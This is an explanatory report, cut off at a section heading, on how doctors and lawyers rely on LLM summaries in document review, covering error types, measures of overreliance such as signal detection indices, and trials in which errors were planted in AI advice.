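# Trust in AI for clinical and legal document review: source evidence and overreliance

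## Document review with AI and the errors it makes

Document review is the reading of a set of records to find, extract or summarise what matters to a decision. For example, a hospital doctor reviews a new patient's long medical history, and a lawyer reviews a company's contracts to learn what they allow when a client wants to buy it. Both professions now hand part of this reading to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text by predicting it from context. The doctor or lawyer then reads a page or two of prose in place of the file and must decide which of its statements to accept. They can err by accepting a wrong statement (overreliance) or rejecting a correct one (underreliance). Medical researchers have studied how doctors make this decision in trials, sometimes by planting errors in the AI's output. In law, the evidence comes mostly from court records and a few experiments.

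### The work

In medicine the central task is chart review, which means reading a patient's record before seeing or admitting them. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) studied chart review for people arriving at hospital with heart failure. Their records can contain hundreds or thousands of notes, and the admitting doctor has often never met them. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which doctors spent over five minutes on each chart. Notes also grew 60% longer over a decade.

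LLMs can also draft discharge summaries, which doctors write to describe a hospital stay to whoever treats the patient next. At Stanford, staff can ask questions about a patient's record through a chat window called ChatEHR. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that it had 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in the first three months after launch. Summaries were the most common request.

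Clinical and legal reviewers both do data extraction, which means asking the same questions of many documents and collecting the answers in a table. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) name three products as examples: Elicit for research papers, and Nuix and Legora for legal files.

Lawyers have used machine review longest in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. In the older method, which Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes, lawyers label a sample of documents and the software learns from their labels. LLM tools can work without that sample. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn disclosed that an LLM tool was making the final decision on which documents to produce, while people checked samples from each category. The pool held 204,444 documents, and two people's files alone came to over 800 gigabytes. The plaintiffs asked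 for a wider search and for error rates but never objected to the AI itself. The court refused both requests in July 2026. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), who wrote the 2012 opinion that first approved the older method, calls this the first federal decision to accept this use of generative AI.

Contract review is closer to a doctor's review of a patient's chart. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) divides one form of contract review into deciding whether a contract supports a given statement and finding the passage that justifies the decision. Lawyers also use LLMs to summarise trial transcripts, build chronologies and research case law.

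### Two invented files

Two made-up cases will serve as examples from here on.

Margaret Doyle, 71, comes to an emergency department with pneumonia. None of the doctors on duty knows her, and her record has 412 notes from eleven years. The admitting doctor asks an LLM tool for a one-page history.

Lindqvist Packaging sells boxes to Harrow Foods under a 64-page agreement from 2021 that has been amended twice. A lawyer whose client wants to buy Lindqvist asks an LLM tool for a report on the agreement's main terms.

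### From file to answer

Every LLM has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. The limit is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A long medical record may exceed it. Even when the record fits, sending all of it is slow and expensive and fills the model's input with irrelevant material, as Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*. Most tools therefore search the record for relevant passages first.

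Suppose the lawyer asks how either side can end the Lindqvist agreement. The steps are roughly these:

1. Software splits the agreement and its amendments into passages.
2. A search engine scores each passage for similarity to the question, by shared words or by a numerical representation of meaning, and picks the best few.
3. The tool puts those passages and the question into a prompt.
4. The LLM writes an answer from the prompt.
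5. The tool may attach an evidence pointer to each statement, such as a citation or a link to a passage.

Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Designs vary considerably. ChatEHR loads the record itself, limited to a time range and a set of sources that the user picks, and splits it into chunks if it is too long for the model. Verma and colleagues used an LLM to extract facts on a fixed list of heart-failure topics from selected notes, then used an LLM to turn the extracts into a summary with references at the bottom.

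Errors can occur in the search or in the writing. If the search misses the second Lindqvist amendment, the LLM never receives it, and the answer describes the agreement as it stood before that change. Even if the search finds the amendment, the LLM can misstate it or leave it out. The ten physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues ran into both problems. In one case, the tool's token limit cut its input to two notes. In another, the summary omitted a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although the tool had processed a note that recorded it.

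A model given the right passages may still not keep to them. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran one query 100 times through a clinical retrieval system. The system produced unfounded content 5% of the time with no earlier conversation and 40% of the time after ten earlier exchanges.

### Five kinds of error

The table shows what each kind of error could look like in the two reports.

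| Error | Meaning | Doyle's history | Lindqvist report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A statement with no basis anywhere in the file | "Gallbladder removed in 2016." No note mentions such an operation. | "Harrow must buy all its boxes from Lindqvist." The agreement has no exclusivity clause. |
| Misread fact | A statement that gets wrong something the file contains | "Ejection fraction 55%." The heart scan of May 2026 shows 35%. | "Liability capped at $20 million." The cap in clause 9 is $2 million. |
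| Misgrounded statement | A statement that cites a real source which does not support it | "Kidney function stable since 2023," with a link to a kidney clinic letter. The letter covers only her blood pressure. | "Disputes go to arbitration in London," with a link to clause 21. That clause only makes English law apply. |
| Omission | Relevant information that the output leaves out | Nothing on her penicillin allergy, which is in a letter of 2017. | Nothing on clause 14.2, under which Harrow may end the agreement if Lindqvist changes owner. |
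| Outdated fact | A statement that was once true and that a later document overrides | "Takes warfarin." Her cardiologist replaced it with apixaban in February 2026. | "Either side may leave on 90 days' notice." The second amendment made it 180. |

(Ejection fraction is the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. At 55% it is normal; at 35% it points to a weak heart.)

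Some of these errors are harder to detect than others. A doctor can catch the ejection fraction error by checking the scan report. The gallbladder operation is harder to catch because no note contradicts it. *CuraView* (2026), a paper on detecting errors of this sort, describes a similar case, an appendectomy that never took place, which can be detected only by the lack of supporting evidence. Confirming that there is no such evidence can mean searching all 412 notes. The warfarin entry can mislead even a doctor who checks its source, because an older note does list warfarin and a link to that note would appear to confirm the entry.

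A misgrounded statement may still be true. Blood tests elsewhere in the record might show that Doyle's kidneys are stable, even though the linked source does not support that statement. Misgrounding also differs from the better-known legal error of citing court cases that do not exist, because the source is real and the link to it works. An omission leaves the reader no statement to check.

Much of the literature calls several of these errors "hallucinations", but studies define the term differently. Shah and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if the source text doesn't support it, such as a procedure that the record never mentions, and as an inaccuracy if it contradicts the source, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5. Kahl and colleagues found a summary that described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate when it was severe in the note. They classed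 this as a hallucination, but it is an inaccuracy under Shah and colleagues' definitions. Error rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare without reading the definitions.

Reported error rates also depend on whether a study counts by summary or by sentence. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) reports that, of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something clinically relevant and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Asgari and colleagues, whose results appear in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, counted by sentence and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% across 12,999 sentences. The two findings are closer than they look. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors fall independently, a 40-sentence summary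 has about a 45% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9853⁴⁰).

### What current models can do

Several of these results come from old models. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. GPT-5.1, available by late 2025, can handle 400,000.

Models have since become very good at not contradicting the record. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* ranks them on questions about long, fragmented medical records, and a response passes only if it is complete and makes no claim that conflicts with the record. In late 2026 the best scores were 98.9% for accuracy alone and 64.8% for completeness alone, and no model passed on more than 43.9% of the questions. On this evidence, the remaining errors are mostly omissions. However, a test for conflicts may undercount invented facts, since an invention like Doyle's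 gallbladder operation doesn't conflict with anything in the record.

Legal AI systems can also meet most of the requirements they are graded on and still rarely complete a whole task correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* sets 120 tasks across 24 practice areas. One of its public sample tasks, similar to the Lindqvist case, is to read the contracts of a company that is up for sale and report every clause that a change of owner would trigger. The leading system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the grading criteria, but it met all of them without a serious hallucination, meaning one that could mislead a reader on a point of substance, in only about a fifth of tasks. It produced roughly one serious hallucination in every 33 tasks. A lawyer who judged systems only by how much of the assignment they covered would prefer Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which met 96.0% of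 the criteria but averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task, about fifty times as many.

The fair comparison for AI is human work, which also contains errors. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 questions of US legal research. The AI products were more accurate, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Accepting such a system's output is often right, and distrusting all of it would discard a lot of good work, but it is difficult to identify the statements that are wrong.

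### Why the reader is in a poor position to notice

An LLM's wrong statements read as well as its right ones. A tired colleague's mistakes often come with signs of haste, such as a gap or a half-finished sentence, but "ejection fraction 55%" is as fluent as "ejection fraction 35%", and both are ordinary values. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) notes that newer models tend to produce plausible content that is hard to verify, whereas older ones produced outright fabrications. For an experiment, Irons and colleagues generated convincing errors by asking an LLM for answers that were "plausible but incorrect". The correct main finding of one article, on protecting a rare bird, was that feeding predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The false version said that feeding them raised breeding success by 35%, and a reader would have to open the article to tell which was right.

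AI review tools are meant to save people from having to open the source. Verma and colleagues gave eight physicians LLM summaries alongside the full record and asked them questions about patients with heart failure. The physicians used the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions. This did not measurably reduce their accuracy, as they answered 88.0% of questions correctly with the summary and 86.4% from the record. But a doctor who answers from the summary alone has no second source to check it against and will repeat its errors.

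How much an AI tool's errors matter depends on what the reader already knows. Many doctors now use ambient scribes, tools that record a consultation and draft the note. Haimovich and Fazel (2026) warn in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* that a scribe can drop details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make things up. But the doctor who checks the draft was in the room and can compare it with what they remember.

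Doyle's admitting doctor has no such memory. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) observe that a summary of years of records is often a clinician's first contact with the patient's history, and argue that such a reader may struggle to tell a rare but true detail from a model's error. The argument is persuasive, though it rests on earlier work. Their own study of 46 clinicians measured how usable an interface was, not how many errors the clinicians caught. Doyle's family doctor of ten years would question the gallbladder operation and the warfarin, but the admitting doctor would read both as new information about her. The lawyer for Lindqvist's buyer is in the same position as the admitting doctor, while the lawyer who negotiated the agreement in 2021 would notice at once that clause 14.2 was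 missing.

Good results with AI-written visit notes are weak evidence about AI summaries of unfamiliar files. Haimovich and Fazel found randomised trials of ambient scribes, which draft visit notes, but much less evidence on outcomes for chart summaries, where the reader has the least to check the summary against.

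## Trust, reliance and how overreliance is measured

Trust is the belief that one can depend on an AI's output, and reliance is what one does with that output. A doctor can have little trust in an AI summary and still rely on it heavily. Suppose Margaret Doyle's admitting doctor thinks the history tool is unreliable but copies its medication list into the admission note unchecked because six other patients are waiting.

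### Belief and behaviour

Lee and See (2004) distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people who work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. They treat trust as an attitude that grows out of beliefs about what a machine can do, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow. Workload, confidence in one's own skill and the effort of using the machine also affect reliance. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when factors such as time pressure are involved. Trust and reliance do tend to rise and fall together. Irons and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between trust in the AI and acceptance of its answers, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation in acceptance unexplained.

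Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for watching what people do. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. If the scale predicted missed failures, the high scorers would have been expected to detect fewer.

Lee and See also describe well-placed trust as calibrated, meaning that its level matches what the system can do, and as having high functional specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions rather than to the system as a whole. A doctor with this kind of trust might accept the tool's account of Doyle's past operations but check its list of current drugs, having learned that the tool often misses recent changes. The doctor still can't tell from how often the tool gets drugs wrong whether the warfarin entry is wrong.

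### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The vocabulary for bad reliance also predates LLMs. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, use "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley find that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers did not allow for how rare the dangerous condition was. If a tool flagged forty clauses of the Lindqvist agreement as risky and only two mattered, the lawyer might well stop reading the flags.

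Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching and judging for oneself, is one of several causes of overreliance. A reviewer may also accept a wrong statement because they do not know the subject or, as Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Show me the evidence*, because they want to avoid responsibility for the decision.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) describes two types of error that automation bias produces. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. Doyle's doctor would make this error by treating her as a warfarin patient while the cardiologist's letter about apixaban was open on the screen. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. The doctor would make this error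 by prescribing a penicillin for Doyle's pneumonia because the AI history listed no allergy.

Omission errors are harder to measure because a study that records only which statements people accept will miss them. All the measures below miss them for this reason.

### Why an acceptance rate misleads

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people agree with the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two such measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes their answer to the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found each measure in eight of them. They note that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate, because neither depends on whether the AI was right.

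Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 AI answers, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong. Reviewer A accepts 70 at random, which on average means 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts 63 right answers and 7 wrong ones. Both accept 70% of the answers, but A judges only 58 correctly on average (49 accepted and 9 rejected), while B judges 86 correctly (63 accepted and 23 rejected).

Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an AI is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who accepts 70% of its answers may judge anywhere from 40% to 100% of all its answers correctly. A reviewer must accept answers at the AI's accuracy rate to get a perfect score, but doing so guarantees very little. Irons and colleagues used about 70% acceptance as their benchmark for appropriate reliance because 70% of the AI's answers in their study were right. Reviewer A would have met that benchmark without reading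 anything, but Irons and colleagues also scored the wrong answers separately.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A better method keeps right and wrong answers apart from the start. It needs two proportions:

- **H** = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers
- **F** = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

F is the rate of overreliance, and 1 − H is the rate of underreliance. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise, combines them into two further measures:

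- **Discrimination:** d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- **Acceptance threshold:** c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For instance, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.233) is −0.73.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the reviewer an impression of how right it is. Right answers look better on average, but the impressions of right and wrong answers form overlapping bell curves of the same width. The reviewer accepts every answer that looks better than some threshold. d′ is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, and c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting.

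| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 49 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 21 | 7 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| d′ | 0 | 2.01 |
| c | −0.52 | −0.28 |

Reviewer A cannot tell right from wrong at all. Reviewer B can, though not perfectly, and leans slightly towards accepting.

The two measures help most when something changes a reviewer's behaviour. Suppose a warning about AI errors makes B more cautious, so that B now accepts 54 right answers and 3 wrong ones. Overreliance has fallen from 7 cases to 3, but d′ is still about 2.0. Only the threshold has moved, from −0.28 to +0.27, and B now judges 81 answers correctly, down from 86. Counting only the cases of overreliance would make the warning look like a success.

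B avoids four wrong acceptances but adds nine rejections of right answers, so the change is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times the harm of rejecting a right one. That is surely true of the liability cap in the Lindqvist agreement, where a lawyer who rejects the correct figure only has to check clause 9, but it may not be true of the spelling of a company's address.

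The share of correct judgements can also mislead, especially when the AI is good. If 98 of the 100 answers were right, the original B, with the same H and F, would judge about 90 correctly. A reviewer who accepted everything unread would judge 98 correctly but have an F of 1, so finding out whether human review catches errors requires looking at F itself.

F is hard to estimate when errors are rare, which is one reason researchers plant errors. They still need to plant enough, because with only three, a reviewer's F can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, so analysts have to adjust the counts, commonly by adding half a case, before they can calculate d′.

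### Counting changes of mind

H and F show which answers a reviewer accepted, but not whether the AI changed the reviewer's mind. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) argues that the difference matters ethically. AI advice that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis is worse than advice that agrees with a diagnosis that was already wrong.

Their method asks people to answer alone, shows them the AI's advice and lets them answer again. It then counts only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ in correctness:

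- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = right answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

A person who always switched when they should, and never when they shouldn't, would score 1 on both.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this with 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. Among people who saw only the AI's verdict, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. The researchers took the RSR as a sign that people could often recognise wrong advice. It seems more likely that people were mostly just reluctant to switch. An RSR of 71.9% means that they abandoned a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as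 they abandoned a wrong answer for right advice.

In a second group, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR stayed about the same, at 69.5%, which suggests that participants were slightly better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. But they still judged only 56.3% of reviews correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

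Researchers have not settled on one method of measuring overreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten counted how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice, ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that classifies the AI's influence as helpful or harmful. The choice of method changes the results. Suppose Doyle's doctor wrongly guesses that her heart is pumping normally, then reads the tool's incorrect "ejection fraction 55%" and accepts it. Under the first method, this counts as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude the case because the tool only confirmed the doctor's own mistake.

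Switching measures suit diagnosis, where a doctor can form an opinion before seeing the AI's, but they suit document review less well. Doyle's doctor has no first answer about her 2016 operations, and could form one only by reading the notes that the tool was supposed to save them from reading. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people asked for one may cling to it. H and F need no first answer, so they are better for most of the work that doctors and lawyers give to LLMs. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used mostly lay people or crowd workers, so the existing results provide little evidence about professionals.

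### What to compare wrong advice with

A trial of overreliance also needs a comparison group, and the choice of group determines what the trial can show. The invented figures below show how often doctors might correctly answer the same questions about a patient's record under four conditions, with equal time in each.

| What the doctors receive | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Right AI advice | 85% |
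| No advice | 70% |
| Wrong AI advice | 55% |
| The same wrong information from a colleague | 60% |

Comparing wrong advice with right advice gives a gap of 30 points. Qazi and colleagues made this comparison in a trial with physicians. The comparison shows how much the quality of the AI's output affects the final answer, but it doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because half of the gap here comes from right advice helping the other group.

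The harm from wrong advice, measured against no advice, is 15 points. A hospital can use this figure to estimate how an AI error affects doctors who would otherwise have worked alone. In document review, the comparison depends heavily on the time limit, because doctors without the tool have to read the record themselves and a generous limit will inflate their scores.

Neither comparison can show that people defer to machines in particular. Lee and See cite research in which people reacted to computers much as they do to human collaborators, so a doctor misled by an AI summary might have been just as misled by the same error in a colleague's handover note. Testing this requires giving another group the same wrong information under a human name. In the table, 10 of the 15 points of harm would have occurred under a human name too, and the other 5 come from the source being an AI. A trial without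 this group can show that wrong AI output misleads doctors, which is reason enough to worry, but it can't separate automation bias from ordinary trust in a plausible source.

Court rulings have no comparison group, so nobody can calculate H or F from them. Judges see the wrong statements that lawyers accepted and filed, but rarely the wrong ones that lawyers caught or the right ones that lawyers threw out.

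### When accepting a wrong answer was reasonable

Suppose the Lindqvist tool is right about 98% of contract terms, and that the lawyer, reading 64 pages and two amendments in an afternoon, would be right about 90%. Was it overreliance for the lawyer to accept the tool's statement that liability is capped at $20 million, when the cap is actually $2 million?

On the outcome view, a lawyer who accepts a wrong output has overrelied on the AI. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this is the wrong test. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. An uncertain person is clearly sensible to defer to that AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. They also object that identical decisions can be judged differently on the outcome view. If two loan applicants look exactly alike and only one defaults, following the same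 AI advice was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. They instead consider reliance appropriate when the person, given what they knew, could expect the AI to do better than they would.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. They compare how often the person follows the AI with how often an ideally rational person would, and define overreliance as following it more often than that.

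Suppose a lawyer and an AI tool disagree on 100 contract terms, and exactly one of them is right about each. Sixty terms have never been amended, and the tool is right on 57 of them. Forty have been amended, and the tool is right on only 16 of these, while the lawyer is right on the other 24. The best policy is to follow the tool on the unamended terms and the lawyer's own reading on the rest, which gives 81 correct answers (57 + 24). A lawyer who always follows the tool overrelies on it and gets 73, and Guo and colleagues call the loss of eight correct answers reliance loss. A lawyer who follows the tool on 60 terms picked at random relies on it as often as the best policy does but gets only about 55 right, and they call the shortfall from 81 discrimination loss.

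Even a reviewer following the best policy accepts three wrong statements. Under the outcome view, these are three cases of overreliance. Guo and colleagues count none, because they define overreliance by a pattern of decisions rather than a single one.

The decision view is the fairer way to judge a person, but examples such as predicting loan defaults fit document review imperfectly. Whether a borrower will default is partly chance, and nobody can look up the answer in advance. The lawyer did not have to choose between the tool's reading and a hurried one of their own, because they could have opened clause 9, where the liability cap is written. Checking would have taken a minute and a mistake could cost $18 million, so accepting the figure unchecked was a poor decision even from a tool that is right 98% of the time. Ruling out Doyle's gallbladder operation, however, might take hours that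 an emergency doctor does not have, so accepting that entry was overreliance by outcome but perhaps not by decision.

The decision view also has a weakness. If a tool is usually more accurate than its reviewer and checking is slow, accepting any single statement may be reasonable, but a reviewer who accepts them all lets every error through. Fok and Weld concede that a team that defers to the AI on its past record alone can never do better than the AI. Hospitals and law firms that require human review do so to catch errors, and the outcome count, F, measures that. From here on, this report uses "overreliance" in the outcome sense, as most trials do, so the word alone does not imply that anyone was careless.

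## What trials with clinicians found

### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what doctors do when an LLM gives them wrong advice. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written patient vignettes. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they chose, diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024.

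Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could see GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could see versions with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. The trial's public registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed, without knowing which group each answer came from.

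| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model and are a little larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points.

These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations, because three of the second group's six vignettes had no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap in correct top diagnoses on the other three would be about 29 points, a fall from roughly nine in ten to six in ten. Some physicians also never saw the wrong advice, since about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. The effect on those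 who saw it was probably larger still.

### What the trial could not measure

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the 14-point gap was harm from wrong advice. Hints from other trials conflict. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use an LLM with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. If good advice helped the Pakistani physicians as little as that, nearly all of the 14 points were harm. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more recent work suggesting that LLM support may help more when doctors also get AI training, as all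 of Qazi's physicians had. In that case, much of the gap would come from the second group missing good advice on three vignettes, and that group might even have outscored doctors working alone.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) object to the trial on other grounds, arguing that wrong information from a colleague would also mislead a doctor. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports on a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-written consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or from a human. The adoption rate covers both good and bad advice, so the study does not directly compare the effects of wrong advice from AI and from colleagues, but it makes a large effect specific to AI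 less likely.

Their objection also concerns how a doctor should respond to AI advice, which depends on whether the doctor or the AI is more accurate and whether they make different mistakes. Suppose a doctor working alone would diagnose 75 of 100 patients correctly and an AI would diagnose 90. If the doctor would also get the AI's ten failures wrong, always deferring to the AI gives 90 correct diagnoses, and the doctor's review cannot improve on that. If the doctor would get eight of those ten right, they could reach 98 by recognising those eight cases and deferring on the rest. Qazi and colleagues decided where the errors fell, so their trial cannot show which of these situations is closer to real practice.

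The objection is right that the trial did not isolate "automation bias", but it weakens the practical finding much less. Hospitals often justify using LLMs by saying that a doctor will read the output and catch the mistakes. The doctors in this trial had more AI training than most of their colleagues will get, were free to ignore the advice, and were expected to spot errors of this kind. They were still a good deal less accurate than doctors who had sound advice. A colleague's error might have misled them too, but that doesn't make a wrong diagnosis any better for the patient. The comparison with colleagues matters more for choosing a remedy, such as the behavioural nudge that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested on 72 physicians.

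### Summaries, messages and letters

A vignette gives doctors all the facts, and they have to judge what those facts mean. There is less evidence on document review, where doctors often have to find out whether a stated fact is true.

The chart-review study by Verma and colleagues most closely matches the situation of Margaret Doyle's admitting doctor. Eight physicians each reviewed the same eight patients and filled in a 19-item questionnaire about each one. For alternate patients, the record included an LLM summary, and the physicians answered most questions about those patients from the summary alone.

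| | Record and summary | Record only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.7% | 88.1% |
| Minutes per patient | 9.45 | 10.30 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was small, with about 30 completed reviews in each condition. A rough calculation from the reported spread of scores puts the effect on accuracy between a loss of about five points and a gain of about three, so the result offers only limited reassurance. Physicians did slightly better on the questions they answered from the summary alone, but they chose those questions themselves and may have picked the easier ones.

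The physicians seem to have been somewhat selective about when to rely on the summary alone. They did so 82.7% of the time for past heart procedures, but only 27.6% of the time for reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. They may have been more careful about drug safety, or the summaries may have covered it badly. Several physicians noticed inaccuracies or gaps in the summaries and trusted them less afterwards.

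All eight physicians still said they were likely or very likely to use such summaries in practice, and seven said the summaries would save them time. The measured saving was 51 seconds per patient and could have been chance, although physicians who used the summary for more questions did finish faster. The physicians also valued the references and suggested showing them when the cursor hovers over a statement, so that nobody would have to scroll to the bottom to find a source.

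Verma and colleagues planted no errors, so their study gives no rate of overreliance. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in a simulation of a routine office task. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the researchers looked at whether the physicians corrected these before "sending" the replies.

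On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, an F of about 0.67. Only one of the twenty addressed the errors in all four. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and there were only about 53 misses in total. The four drafts must therefore have been about equally hard to catch, so one unusually difficult error can't explain the result.

Of the same physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The format may have contributed to the missed errors, since accepting a ready-to-send draft takes one click, while correcting it takes thought and typing. F cannot show whether the physicians read carefully and failed to see the errors or barely read at all. Separating those explanations would also require knowing how often they rewrote drafts that were already correct.

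People at work can also choose not to use the tool, an option the simulation did not test. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system for most of a year. Overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. An unused draft cannot mislead a patient, so a high miss rate in a simulation does not necessarily mean a high rate of harm. But low overall use does not show how carefully people read the drafts they did send.

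The best recent evidence on whether clinicians check AI-written letters and summaries is a survey, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026). It covered 126 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian teaching hospital between January and March 2026. Of these, 56 used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, and the most common tasks were referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries.

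These regular users said that they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of the 56 (64.3%) had encountered at least one error that, if uncorrected, could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. The share exposed to such errors is probably higher, because people are unlikely to notice errors in documents they don't check. The reported checking rate may also be too high, because few professionals like to admit that they file documents unread.

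People with more trust in AI output checked less of it, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Trust may lead people to skip checks, or people who check may find errors and lose trust. The survey was taken at one moment, so the two explanations can't be distinguished. Worry about errors doesn't seem to keep people away from the tools, since 73.2% of regular users were concerned about factual errors, compared with 77.1% of everyone else.

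### Does experience protect?

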